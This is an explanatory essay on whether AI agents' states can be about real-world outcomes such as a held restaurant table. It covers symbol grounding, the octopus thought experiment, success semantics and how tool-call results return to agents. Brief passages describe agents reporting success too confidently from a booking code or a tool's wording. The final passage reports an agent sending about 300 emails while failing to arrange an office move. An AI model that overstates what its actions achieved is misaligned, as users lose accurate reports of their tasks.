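# Can AI agents refer to the outside world by acting on it?

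## What would it take for an AI agent's states to be about things outside the computer?

The theory of mental content, a part of philosophy of mind, tries to explain how one thing can be about another, as a thought or a map can be about Paris. Philosophers and computer scientists now ask the same question about language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions over several steps, receiving results as it goes. Some agents send emails and make payments, and whether they succeed depends on facts outside any computer. It is an open question whether that dependence makes their words and internal states about those facts.

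A language model on its own produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its inputs. The software around the model, called the scaffold, runs the call, adds the result to the text that the model processes next, and keeps the agent's memory. An agent's states are inside computers and include vectors, which are long lists of numbers that the model computes between input and output, and pieces of text in the scaffold's memory, such as a note that a task is finished.

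### A table for 7 pm

Suppose that a user asks an agent to book a table at a restaurant for 7 pm. When all goes well, the booking runs through five links:

1. The model writes a tool call.
2. A server sends the request.
3. The restaurant's system writes a record.
4. Staff hold the table.
5. The diner sits down at it.

A booking code comes back after link 3. The scaffold passes it to the model, which writes to the user, "You have a table at 7 pm." The agent receives no information about the later links, but the user wanted somewhere to eat, so the task succeeds only at link 5.

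A restaurant that records a booking usually keeps a table, so the difference between the record and the table usually doesn't matter. But if the restaurant has overbooked, or a waiter gives the table away at ten to seven, the agent has still received the same code it would have received if the table had been kept. The agent can also wrongly report that a booking failed, if the restaurant has recorded it and is holding the table but the connection drops before the code arrives.

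Philosophers call the things near a system on a causal chain proximal and the things far from it distal. In Harnad's (1990) *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, for example, a horse is a distal object, and the shapes it casts on the retina are its proximal projections. In the booking, the code is proximal and the held table is distal, with the restaurant's record in between. But the held table does not cause the booking code in the way that the horse causes the image on the retina. The record leads to both the code and the held table, and the code usually arrives before the staff have done anything about a table. So the code is evidence about the table in the way that a falling barometer is evidence of a storm.

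### Content, reference and error

The content of a state is what it is about, and it determines the conditions under which the state is true or satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a belief that today is sunny. Whether it is true depends on the weather and on its being a belief about sunshine, since a belief that today is hot might have a different truth value on the same day. Beliefs have truth conditions, while desires and instructions have satisfaction conditions. The agent's tool call works like an instruction, which the restaurant may or may not fulfil, and the note the agent later stores works like a belief. Reference is the relation between a word or state and the particular thing or property it is about, as "Paris" refers to Paris.

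On the overbooked evening, the note is false if it is about the table, but if it is about the restaurant's record, it is true and the agent has made no mistake.

Many philosophers hold that nothing can represent unless it can also misrepresent, and this requirement is hard to meet. Joan, another of the encyclopedia's examples, sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. A crude causal theory holds that a state represents whatever always causes it. On that theory Joan has made no error, because a fox caused her belief, so its content must be something like "a cat or a small fox", which is true. Likewise, the agent's note follows from a booking code whether or not the evening is overbooked, so on this theory its content covers both cases and the note can never be false. To say that the agent is wrong about the table, we need a theory on which the note's content includes the table but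 not the overbooking.

There is also the question of which table the agent's state is about. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who sees a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street as a cat. The representation is a state of the person's brain, its target is the newspaper, and its content is *cat*. For the agent, the target would be one table in one restaurant on one evening. The agent has had contact with that table only through a computer server, so we also need to explain what makes that table the target.

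### Meaning that readers lend

An entry in a restaurant's paper reservation book that reads "7 pm, two people" is about a table only because the staff write and read it that way. Its meaning is extrinsic. A diner's belief that the table is waiting seems different, since it would be about the table even if nobody interpreted the diner. Philosophers call that kind of meaning intrinsic. The agent's sentence to the user certainly has extrinsic meaning, because the user reads English, but whether it also has intrinsic meaning is disputed.

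The classic reason for doubt is Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning intrinsic to an AI program that manipulates them by rules sensitive only to their shapes, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He gives the example of a person who has to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Each unknown string leads only to more unknown strings, never to the things they refer to. In a footnote, he adds that the task would be just as impossible with the entire body of Chinese-language literature, including computer programs.

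His own proposal was to ground symbols in the senses. A system would learn to pick out horses and stripes from their sensory projections, and "zebra" would then inherit its grounding as "horse with stripes". He was scornful of the idea that a symbol-manipulating module only needs to be connected to peripheral devices, which he thought badly underestimates how hard it is to pick out the objects and events that symbols refer to. A booking tool is such a device, so giving a model tools does not by itself answer his objection.

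Harnad exempted neural networks from the symbol grounding problem, unless they were intended as symbol systems. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that language models, which are neural networks, face a closely related problem, because vectors that encode statistical relations between words seem as cut off from the world as the symbols in the dictionary. They distinguish five things that researchers mean by "grounding". The relevant one here is referential grounding, which is whatever connects a representation to the thing in the world that it represents, without relying on an interpreter. Another, epistemic grounding, links words to entries in a database. A booking agent has this kind because it can look up the restaurant's records. But this only links one representation to another, and what the records mean still has to be explained. Coelho Mollo and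 Millière nevertheless think that some language models meet the conditions for referential grounding through their causal and historical relations to the world. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), however, restates Harnad's worry against systems whose representations connect to one another only by statistical association.

### The octopus

The best-known modern statement of this doubt is Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is a linguistic expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. Intents concern something outside language, but text contains only the expressions. Bender and Koller argue that a system that learns from text alone therefore cannot learn M.

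In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how one castaway will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and takes over one side of the conversation. It handles small talk well. When the remaining castaway sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because that reply followed similar messages before. But when a bear attacks and the castaway asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

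Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away eventually. When they put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Their prediction has held up poorly. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that later models often give plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults, and they retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. The octopus's messages still seem to get all their meaning from the people who read them, but this intuition is now only about meaning and is no longer supported by a prediction that the octopus will fail.

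Part of the disagreement is about which kind of meaning is at issue. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) separates inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from referential semantics, which concerns relations between text and the world. A model could infer that a 7 pm booking is an evening booking and that a party of six will not fit at a table for two, but the dictionary and octopus objections to its having referential semantics would still need answering. Søgaard finds five positions in the literature, from "all syntax" to the view that only chatbots trained with human feedback refer, and argues for a sixth, on which language models have both kinds of semantics. He also calls reference weak when it reaches only some representation of the world and strong when it reaches the world itself. For the booking agent, referring to the restaurant's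 record would be weak reference, and referring to the table itself would be strong reference.

### How an agent can fail

An agent differs from the octopus in a way that gives some reason to hope its states can be about the outside world. The octopus succeeds if the castaway accepts its reply, and "Cool idea, great job!" would have worked just as well on an island without coconuts. The booking agent fails if there is no table, however well its messages read. In *Success semantics*, Nanay (2012) gives an everyday example of success depending on the facts in this way, where someone rightly believes that the cookies are in the cupboard but cannot get at them because the door is locked.

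Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems that learn from the form of language alone, and they accept that a system could learn meaning from form together with the right additional data. For example, a model that learned only from the text of Java programs could not work out what the programs do, but unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, would give it partial grounding. An agent that makes a call and receives a result gets something similar. Bender and Koller also count bank accounts and computer file systems among the things outside language that a speaker can mean. By that standard, a restaurant's database is already outside language, though it is still inside a computer, while the table is outside both.

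The octopus's messages also have consequences on land, since the castaway with the bear gets no help, but the octopus has no standard of success that takes in those consequences. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that there is no success without goals, and when other researchers report that their robots communicate successfully, he asks to whom it is a success. The booking agent has several candidate standards: the reward it received in training, the user's satisfaction, or the goal it states for itself. These can differ. Training might reward the agent as soon as a code appears, at link 3, while the user is satisfied only at link 5.

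Two families of theory try to explain content using such facts. According to success semantics, a belief's content is the condition under which actions based on it would fulfil the agent's desires. According to teleosemantics, a state's content depends on what selection or training gave it the function of doing. In the booking case, success semantics seems to favour the diner's seat, since that is where the user's desire, at least, is fulfilled. For teleosemantics, the answer depends on the agent's past, and on which link earned the reward. Teleosemantic theories have long struggled with the distality problem, which is to explain why a state should represent a distal thing and not a proximal one. Garson and Schulte were still arguing about its solution in 2022, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*.

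### Content without consciousness

None of this requires the agent to be conscious or to understand anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they are not claiming that language models know what they mean. According to the earlier edition of the encyclopedia entry, grasping a meaning is a sophisticated state that involves representations *of* meanings, whereas theories of content are meant to explain the more basic matter of how there can be representations *with* meanings at all. Müller likewise divides the grounding problem in two. The easy problem is to explain and reproduce the function of meaning in artificial agents, and only the hard problem involves conscious experience. Harnad, too, allowed that passing every test he proposed would not guarantee that a system had subjective meaning. Neurons in the brain's first visual area are a familiar example. They have the function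 of detecting edges, and one that fires when no edge is present misrepresents the scene, though hardly anyone would say that the neuron understands what an edge is.

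## How does success semantics get content from successful action?

Success semantics goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician. In "Facts and Propositions" (1927), he considered a chicken that refuses to eat a certain kind of caterpillar because of unpleasant experiences with them. The chicken has no word for "poisonous", but Ramsey thought its behaviour could still amount to a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous, because avoiding them is useful if and only if they are. The belief is true if the caterpillars are poisonous.

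Ramsey applied the idea only to simple beliefs. Nanay points out that Ramsey explicitly set aside beliefs that people express in words and consciously assert, which might exclude an agent's note that reads "table booked, 7 pm". In the 1990s J. T. Whyte dropped the restriction and turned Ramsey's remark into a theory of beliefs and desires in general.

### Beliefs, desires and a circle

On Whyte's theory, a state is the belief that P if it tends to combine with the agent's desires to cause behaviour that would fulfil those desires if P. Suppose that Mary wants to eat the food in front of her only if it is safe, and some state of her brain combines with this desire to make her leave the food alone. Leaving it gives her what she wants if the food is poisoned, so the state is a belief that it is poisoned. An octopus or a computer could have the same belief, whatever its states were made of, as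 long as they had the same tendencies.

The condition P is different from the outcome the agent wants. Dokic and Engel (2004) explain in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* that outcomes vary with desires, while the truth condition is whatever stays the same in the world and lets all the actions succeed. A diner who believes a table is waiting might go there to eat, send a friend or promise a colleague a good dinner, and each plan depends on the table. So even if a booking succeeds only when the diner sits down, at link 5, the agent's note could be about the table the staff are holding, at link 4.

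Because the principle mentions desires, Whyte also needs an account of what a desire is for. He proposes that a state is the desire that O if it tends to combine with the agent's beliefs to cause behaviour that would bring about O if those beliefs were true. Each principle now relies on the other, which could be harmless if together they were specific enough to settle what the agent believes and wants, but they aren't. For example, we could read the agent's note as "the staff are holding a table" and the state that serves as its goal as "the diner gets a seat". Telling the user about the booking would then fulfil the goal if the note is true, as both principles require. But both principles would also hold if we read the note as "the restaurant's system has a record" and the goal as "the user gets a message that matches the record". To choose between these readings, we need some other way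 of finding out what the agent wants.

### Cherries and normal conditions

Whyte avoids the problem by starting with basic desires, whose content he identifies without mentioning beliefs. A basic desire is for O if getting O would end the desire in a way that makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever led to O the next time the desire is active. The repetition condition is needed because other things can end a desire. A hard blow to the stomach may stop someone wanting cherries, but it won't encourage them to get hit again. *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions* (Chandler 2006) gives the example of someone who wants chocolate and goes to the fridge. Getting chocolate ends the desire and makes them more likely to go to the fridge next time, so the desire was for chocolate.

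Once some desires have contents, the belief principle is supposed to supply the contents of the beliefs that combine with them, and the desire principle then supplies the contents of the remaining desires, such as the desire to be cremated. That desire can't work like the desire for chocolate, because the person who had it is dead and no longer wants anything by the time it is fulfilled.

Whyte noticed that his test for basic desires can go wrong in both directions. Suppose Prema wants to possess cherries and someone slips some into her handbag. She has what she wanted but doesn't know it, so the desire persists and she learns nothing. Or suppose she wants to eat genuine cherries, which she thinks are healthier, but can't tell them from good imitations. After eating an imitation, she no longer has the desire and goes back to the same seller, although she didn't get what she wanted.

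The booking agent can be in either position. When the booking goes through but the code never arrives, the agent is like Prema with the cherries in her handbag. On an overbooked evening, the code is like an imitation cherry, since the agent stops trying even though there is no table. The comparison fits least well on reinforcement. Developers usually don't change a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while people use it, so a booking on Tuesday doesn't by itself make the agent more likely to book the same way on Wednesday. The learning that Whyte's test requires would mostly have to happen during training.

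Whyte's solution was that a basic desire is for whatever would satisfy it in this reinforcing way under normal conditions. To explain what makes conditions normal, he proposed that O must go on satisfying the desire however much the agent's perception improved. With sharper senses, Prema would notice the cherries in her bag and reject the imitations. He couldn't define normal conditions as those in which the agent gets what the desire is for, because that would be circular, or as the usual conditions, because mistakes can be usual.

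Anandi Hattiangadi has objected that we can't decide what counts as an improvement without assuming what the agent wants. What Prema would do if she could see subatomic particles seems irrelevant to her desire. A sharper palate might also give her a new desire, for cherries of one exact acidity, and then her choices would not show what she wanted before. The booking agent raises the same difficulty. With a camera in the dining room, it might see that the table was taken and go on looking for a restaurant. With a better view of the restaurant's database, it would see that its record was in order and stop. Both are improvements, but to say which one is relevant, we would already need to know whether the agent wanted a table or a record.

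Chandler has a simpler objection to the next step. Whyte's belief principle concerns *any* desire with which the belief might combine, so the content of one basic desire is not enough to fix the content of a belief. We would also need the contents of all the other desires that the belief combines with, which have not yet been fixed. If the belief combines with no other desires, it can't be used to fix the contents of any others.

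### Starting from sensations

Shojaeenejad (2017), in the thesis *Success Semantics*, tries to repair Whyte's theory by starting from "immediate desires", whose content doesn't depend on the agent's other mental states. A later version starts from sensory inclinations, which are the urges, likes and dislikes that come with itches, hunger, thirst, pleasure and pain. A sensory inclination is for an internal state of the agent, such as the experience of a scratch or of a cherry-like taste. That state ends the inclination and reinforces whatever produced it. An infant or a vole can have these inclinations without being able to think about its own experiences.

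On this view, Prema's desires to possess cherries and to eat genuine ones are not basic, because whether they go away depends on what she believes. Her inclination towards a cherry-like taste is basic, and an imitation cherry really satisfies it. She might even discover that she had only been craving the taste.

The theory then assigns content level by level. The lowest representations combine with sensory inclinations to cause behaviour. Their content is the condition in the outside world under which that behaviour would satisfy the inclinations. They might represent that there is an object ahead, that it will taste like a cherry and that it is soft enough to chew. Any of these can be wrong, for example if the object is a cherry tomato or a painted rock. The next level of motivations gets its content from what those motivations would bring about if the lowest representations were correct.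 Further representations get their content from those motivations, and so on. This version seems to avoid Chandler's objection, because sensory inclinations alone fix the content of the lowest representations, whatever other desires those representations later combine with.

A representation needs little to have content at the lowest level. If scientists moved the agent's brain to a vat and a program supplied the same sensations in response to the same commands, its lowest-level representations would be about features of the program. An agent can represent the difference between real cherries and perfect imitations only at a higher level, once it has representations of what causes what. Proponents of this version leave open how success semantics should explain the move to that level.

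It is debatable whether an AI agent has anything like a sensory inclination. The closest equivalent might be a trained tendency that ends when a booking code appears in the text the model processes. The lowest content would then be something like "the restaurant's system will accept this request". That content is about another computer, which is outside the agent, but it isn't about the table. To represent the table, the agent would also need states about where codes come from and what usually follows from them.

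### What would make the message succeed?

Suppose, for now, that the agent wants what the user wants, a seat for the user at 7 pm. The agent's stored note leads it to stop and tell the user that the table is booked. This action succeeds if the restaurant has a table for the user at 7 pm, not merely if a code has arrived. So on this assumption, success semantics gives the answer we hoped for, that the note is about the table.

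A single action can't isolate that condition, though, because its success also depends on the agent's other beliefs. For example, the user won't get a seat if the agent is wrong about the address. Defenders of success semantics therefore compare several actions that rely on the same belief. Suppose the note also leads the agent to order a taxi, invite a friend and cancel a reservation elsewhere. The taxi depends on a belief about the traffic, the invitation on a belief about the friend's plans and the cancellation on a belief about the other restaurant's rules. All three also depend on there being a table at 7 pm, so that is the content of the note. The method has more actions to compare when an agent can use a belief in many ways than when it only ever sends one kind of message.

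### True beliefs and failed actions

A harder problem for the theory is that actions can fail when all the agent's beliefs are true. The agent may correctly believe that the restaurant has a free table and accepts online bookings, but fail to book because the server crashes as the request arrives. Robert Brandom made this objection to Whyte in 1994, arguing that ignorance threatens success as much as error does. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, gives the example of someone who correctly believes they filled a flask with water but goes thirsty because the flask has a hole in it. Supposing that they also falsely believed there was no hole would save the principle in this case, but there seems to be no end to the things that could go wrong, and nobody has a belief about each of them.

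Whyte replied that people who act have one general belief, that nothing will get in the way. Nanay argues that this fails however we define the extra belief. If it is whatever belief we need to be motivated to act, we may not have it, since not believing that a server will crash is different from believing that it won't. People also try things they think have only a chance of working. If the extra belief is whatever would make success certain when added to the others, then true beliefs guarantee success by definition and the theory is vacuous. Brandom made a similar complaint. González de Prado Salas thinks the charge of vacuity is too quick, because we could still learn about a belief by comparing the different actions that follow from it. However, he has another objection to that method, which I return to below.

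John Perry answers that true beliefs lead to success only in normal circumstances, and that the agent doesn't have to know what makes them normal. For example, someone who reaches for a glass of water on the moon may end up with water all over their face, but it would be odd to say that they must have had a false belief about gravity. Some philosophers define normal circumstances as those to which evolution has adapted the agent, which brings success semantics close to teleosemantics.

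Dokic and Engel think that relativising the principle amounts to giving it up, and they defend its original form. They argue that someone who looks out of the window and sees rain is in a position to know that their eyes are working, even if they never checked. Similarly, someone who lifts a glass is in a position to know that it wasn't glued to the table. Dokic and Engel call this knowledge implicit, since the person need not form the belief but would be justified if they did. So people can have all the beliefs about obstacles that the principle requires without thinking about them.

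González de Prado Salas points out that this works only when the action succeeds. Someone who tugs at a glued glass can't know that it isn't glued, and the failed tug doesn't justify believing that it isn't. So there is no false implicit belief to explain the failure, which is what needed explaining. The booking agent's implicit knowledge would be limited even when things go well. A person who lifts a glass feels it rise, whereas an agent that receives a code can work out that the server was running and the connection held, but not whether the restaurant has overbooked.

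### Making success more likely

Nanay gives up the claim that truth guarantees success and narrows the theory to the states that immediately precede action, which he calls pragmatic representations. To pick up an apple, I need to represent its position, size and weight. In his view, these representations are not beliefs. People wearing goggles that shift everything to the left miss when they throw a ball at a basket, but learn to hit it with practice. When they take the goggles off, they miss again, because the state that guides the throw has changed, although their beliefs about where the basket is have not.

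On Nanay's account, the content of such a state is a condition C that raises the probability of the action's success:

P(success | C) > P(success | not C)

This has to hold whatever else is in the agent's mind. If I represent the apple's position and size correctly, I am more likely to grasp it, however confused I am about other things. But I am more likely to *lift* it only if I also know how to lift apples, so the state is about what matters for grasping. Nanay adds that the same representation guides someone who wants to slap Archibald Leach and someone who wants to slap Cary Grant, who is the same man, because it represents where his face is and not who he is.

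This modest version explains less about how an agent's states represent distant outcomes. The state immediately before the agent's tool call would represent what the call needs, such as the restaurant's identifier, the time and the number of people. If that state is correct, the restaurant's system is more likely to accept the request, even if the agent gets other things wrong. But the diner is more likely to sit down only if the agent also tells the user the right time and place. By Nanay's test, the state therefore seems to be about making a valid request, and another theory would have to explain how the agent refers to the table.

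We might keep the table by applying the test of raised probability to beliefs as well. Shojaeenejad proposes something like this, starting with whole sets of beliefs and using raised probability in place of a guarantee. But many conditions raise the probability of success without being what the agent represents. In González de Prado Salas's example, a frog shoots its tongue at a fly. The frog is more likely to catch the fly if the fly is in the same hemisphere. It is also more likely to catch the fly if the fly is slightly to the right of where the frog is aiming than if it is somewhere else in the universe, because a gust of wind might push the tongue that way.

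Choosing the condition that raises the probability most doesn't help. Suppose an agent sends 100 booking requests. The restaurants record 96 and hold tables for 90. Of those 90 diners, 88 sit down and two miss their trains. Nobody gets a seat without both a record and a table. The chance of a seat is 88/96, or about 92%, given a record, and 88/90, or about 98%, given a held table. Both conditions pass Nanay's inequality, since the chance is zero if either is missing, and the table raises it more. But a table together with a punctual train raises it to 100%, and nobody would say that the agent's note was about trains.

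Simon Blackburn's version concerns reference directly. He also denies that truth guarantees success, and asks what explains success when it happens, leaving aside lucky cases. A term refers to a thing if actions based on representations that contain the term typically succeed, when they do, at least partly because of something about that thing. "Table" in the agent's note would then refer to the table if diners get their seats partly because of facts about the table. But diners also get their seats partly because of facts about the record and the server, so "table" would seem to refer to those too. González de Prado Salas doubts that there is a principled way to exclude them, because what belongs in an explanation depends on who is asking. A restaurant manager might explain a successful evening by what the staff did, and an engineer by what the software did.

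Success semantics also has difficulty with agents that are unsure. In an example from *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014), Ida half-believes that p and accepts a bet that costs nothing and pays $500 if p is false. Her bet gets her the money she wants only if p is false, so it is hard to infer the content of her belief from the bet's success. Similarly, an agent that is only half-confident of its booking might phone the restaurant, and the call is most useful if the booking failed. Dokic and Engel answer that the principle is about full beliefs, and that a partial belief has the content it would have if it were held fully. That may be fair, but then we can't infer content from cautious behaviour, which we might want from an agent that handles other people's money.

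### Content or missing obstacle?

González de Prado Salas's main objection applies even if agents somehow represent the absence of every obstacle. Suppose I believe that the water in a pot is boiling. If I'm right, I should be able to cook pasta in it, unless the pasta is rotten. We can exclude the pasta's condition from the belief's content by looking at another action based on the same belief, such as using the water to calibrate a thermometer to 100°C. Enough salt in the water would ruin the calibration but not the cooking, so comparing the two actions excludes the salt as well. However, very low air pressure makes water boil at a much lower temperature, which would ruin both. We could add a third action, but there may always be another obstacle that affects all of them. An agent is disposed to do only so many things with a belief, and these may not be enough to separate its truth condition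 from everything else that has to go right.

The central difficulty in getting a distant outcome into the content of the agent's note is that success semantics works from success and failure alone. Suppose that a waiter gives the table away at ten to seven. The taxi, the invitation and the cancelled reservation all turn out to be mistakes. We could say that the note was about the table and was false. We could also say that it was about the booking record and was true, and that the waiter was an unforeseen obstacle, like the hole in the flask. The user has nowhere to sit either way, so success semantics can't tell us whether the note was about the table or the record.

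This gets worse the further the outcome is from the agent, because each link adds conditions that all the agent's later actions share. Giving the agent more things to do may not help either. Suppose it can also use the note to move the booking to 8 pm, which requires the restaurant's record but not the table at 7 pm. The staff normally hold a table because there is a record, so the record may be the only thing that all the agent's actions now depend on. Comparing more actions would then move the content closer to the agent.

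González de Prado Salas allows that success conditions exactly match one kind of belief, the belief that a particular action will succeed in the present circumstances. An agent could believe this about its message to the user. But success semantics was meant to explain ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that there is water in a glass or a table at a restaurant.

### Whose success?

I assumed above that the agent wants what the user wants. The result changes if we use one of the other standards of success.

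| Standard | What fulfils it | What "stop and tell the user" depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A training reward for booking codes | A code in the log | A code has arrived |
| The user's satisfaction | A seat at 7 pm | The restaurant has a table for the user |
| The agent's stated goal, "book a table for 7 pm" | A booking | The restaurant has accepted the booking, or is holding a table, depending on what "book" means |

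Whyte's principle applies to the agent's own desires. The user's desire is about the table, but it isn't the agent's. The stated goal is the agent's, but it is in English, and what the agent's words mean is part of what we are trying to explain. The training reward is the nearest thing to Whyte's reinforcement, because we can identify it without interpreting any of the agent's states, but it depends only on what the developers chose to check.

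Müller argues that success requires goals, against Floridi and Taddeo's proposal that a simple machine's symbols could get meaning from its own actions, such as following a wall, without the machine having any purpose. He doesn't think goals are sufficient for meaning, since plants have goals but no semantics. He also objects when programmers supply the standard of success from outside, as the booking agent's developers do when they choose its reward. A defender of success semantics could reply that the chicken didn't choose its standard of success either, since it didn't choose to dislike poison.

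## How does a tool call reach the world, and what news comes back?

Which of these standards can shape an agent depends partly on what the agent and its developers learn about what happens after it acts. For example, developers can't reward an agent for a booking that led to dinner unless they learn whether the diner ate there. In most agents that people use today, the scaffold runs a loop that returns information about each action as text, or sometimes as a screenshot.

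### The loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the loop step by step. The developer gives the model a schema for each tool, which describes the tool and the inputs it takes. A booking then goes like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the user's request and the schemas.
2. The model writes a block of text with the name of a tool, say `book_table`, and the inputs: the restaurant, the time and the number of people. It stops there, with a label that marks the stop as a request to use a tool.
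3. The scaffold reads the name and the inputs out of the block and runs the matching code, which contacts the restaurant's server.
4. The scaffold puts whatever the code returns into a result block and sends the whole conversation back to the model, with the result at the end.
5. The model writes either another tool call, which takes the scaffold back to step 3, or a final answer, which ends the loop.

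The loop also ends if the model runs out of room for its answer or refuses the request, so the end of a run isn't evidence that the agent has done the job.

Claude receives the schema and the result, but not the code that runs in between. If a developer replaced the live booking function with one that made up codes, Claude could receive exactly the same text. Developers rely on this when they train and test agents in sandboxes, which are closed environments with imitation tools.

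The developer also chooses the words of the result. A mail server's reply might mean only that it has accepted a message for delivery, but the tool might return "Email sent successfully" to the model. The agent's report to the user would then be too confident because of the developer's wording, even if the model made no mistake. The developer can mark a failed call's result as an error, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains, but only if the code can detect the failure. If the connection drops after a restaurant booking goes through but before the confirmation arrives, the agent may try again and book a second table.

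News can also get lost after it arrives. The conversation grows with every call, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's description of its coding agent, warns that an agent could make hundreds of calls in one turn. That could exhaust the context window, the most text the model can process at once. To keep going, the scaffold has to shorten or leave out some of the earlier text, and a booking code from an hour ago may be lost.

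### Four actions and what comes back

A tool call usually returns its first result within seconds, but the outcome the user wants may take days. How much the result shows about that outcome depends on the kind of action.

| Action | What happens outside the agent | What comes back, and when | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | A mail server takes the message and tries to deliver it | An acceptance, within seconds; perhaps a failure notice, hours or days later | The message lands in a spam folder, or nobody reads it |
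| Paying by card | The customer's bank approves the payment; the money moves later | An approval, within seconds; settlement usually takes a day or more | The merchant cancels the order, or the bank reverses the payment |
| Booking a hotel room | The hotel's system records a reservation | A booking code, usually within seconds | The hotel has sold more rooms than it has |
| Closing a robot's gripper on a cup | Motors move the fingers | Joint positions, many times a second | The fingers hold nothing, or the wrong thing, or the cup slips |

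An email tool normally hands the message to the sender's own mail provider. Acceptance means only that the provider will try to deliver it. If the recipient's server is down, the provider may keep trying for days before it sends a failure notice to the sender's inbox. Even if the recipient's server accepts the message, a filter may hide it. Ordinary mail servers don't report whether a person opened an email. Some senders embed a tracking image to find out, but software can load the image without anybody reading the message.

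A reply is much better evidence, and agents do sometimes get one. In The Indian Express' *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks*, a reporter spent two weeks testing Muse, a free assistant from Meta, and dots, an assistant from OpenAI that costs $100 a month. Both agents filled in a form on a tyre shop's website to ask it to match a lower price. The form going through was evidence about a web server, but the shop soon sent two emails confirming that it would match the price, which were evidence about the shop itself. Muse also answered eight advertisements for the reporter's former nanny, and two parents responded within an hour. The silence from the other six is hard to interpret, because they may never have seen the message or may have seen it and hired someone else.

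Card payments have more stages. At authorisation, the bank that issued the card checks it and approves or declines the payment. If the bank approves, it usually sets the money aside. The merchant collects the money later, at settlement. If the merchant never collects it, the authorisation lapses. After settlement the merchant can still refund the customer, and the customer can dispute the charge, sometimes months later.

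Agents now make real payments of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced on 13 November a wallet for agents, first available through dots to subscribers in the United States. The agent shows the user the merchant, items, total and card, and the user approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. The payment network then issues a token, a substitute card number that the merchant can charge, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real one. CiOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026) points out that the user's approval doesn't mean the merchant has taken the order, so the user still needs the merchant's confirmation. Fraud-screening software may also flag a legitimate purchase because an agent made it, and the merchant may then decline or cancel it, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet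 for agent payments*.

A payment can be approved before the flight it pays for is booked. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes a purchase in which an AI travel agent built by the company Booked AI found a flight, and the customer confirmed the flight and the fare. Mastercard's system checked the payment against what the customer had approved. The airline and Travelport, a booking company, processed the booking and issued the ticket only after the payment was authorised. If the agent had told the customer "your flight is booked" as soon as it saw the approved payment, it would have been wrong for a short while, even though the booking went through.

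Some tools let the agent check on a result later. The Indian payments company Cashfree has given agents a tool for checking the status of a payment, according to CiOL's *Cashfree Brings WebMCP To Checkout As AI Agent Payments Go Live* (2026). The customer still has to approve and authenticate the payment. By checking the status again, the agent could learn that a payment had failed, but a parcel could go missing without changing the payment's status.

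A hotel's booking code identifies an entry in a reservation system. Hotels often oversell because they expect some guests not to turn up, and many choose a guest's room only on the day of arrival. So when the agent receives the code, the booking may not yet be for a particular room. Similarly, a restaurant booking may not yet be for a particular table if the restaurant assigns its tables each evening.

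The reporter's hardest test was a table at Sun Moon Studio, a 12-seat restaurant in Oakland with a Michelin star. Muse and dots both failed repeatedly. Then dots sent a message saying, in the reporter's paraphrase, that it had reached the confirmation screen for a table in late November. The reporter counted this as a successful booking, which was reasonable, but it was the reporter who inferred from the screen that the table was booked.

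With a robot's gripper, the news comes faster and from something much closer. Sensors in the joints measure how far the fingers have closed. If the fingers stop before they meet, something is probably between them, but a cup and a tin of the same width would give the same reading. A sheet of paper might give nearly the same reading as an empty grip. The gripper's other advantage over the booking agent is that the cup helps cause the reading by stopping the fingers, whereas the reserved table doesn't cause the booking code.

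### Three uses for the news

The returned message can change the next step of the same run. The scaffold can also store it for later runs, and developers can use it to train a later model.

Every agent that runs the loop uses the result of a tool call to choose its next step. If the result is "no tables at 7 pm", the model may try 7.30, and if it is a booking code, the model will probably stop. But news that arrives after the final answer comes too late to affect the run. If a mail provider gives up on a message two days later, a one-off run is long over, and the failure notice stays in an inbox until someone reads it.

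Agents that stay active for days and have access to email can receive this later news, though it doesn't always help them. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенту OpenAI доручили переїзд офісу, а він засипав усіх листами* (2026), a Ukrainian report of a Business Insider story, describes a startup founder who asked his OpenAI agent to organise an office move. The agent sent about 300 emails in a few days to movers, insurers and building managers. When someone suggested meeting at 9:00, it wrote back to check that this meant Pacific time. When it asked the founder questions, he told it to manage by itself. Several days later it still had no confirmed mover, and he found new ones without it. The agent failed even though it was exchanging messages with people who could have settled the move, and so had far more news than a booking agent gets from a code.

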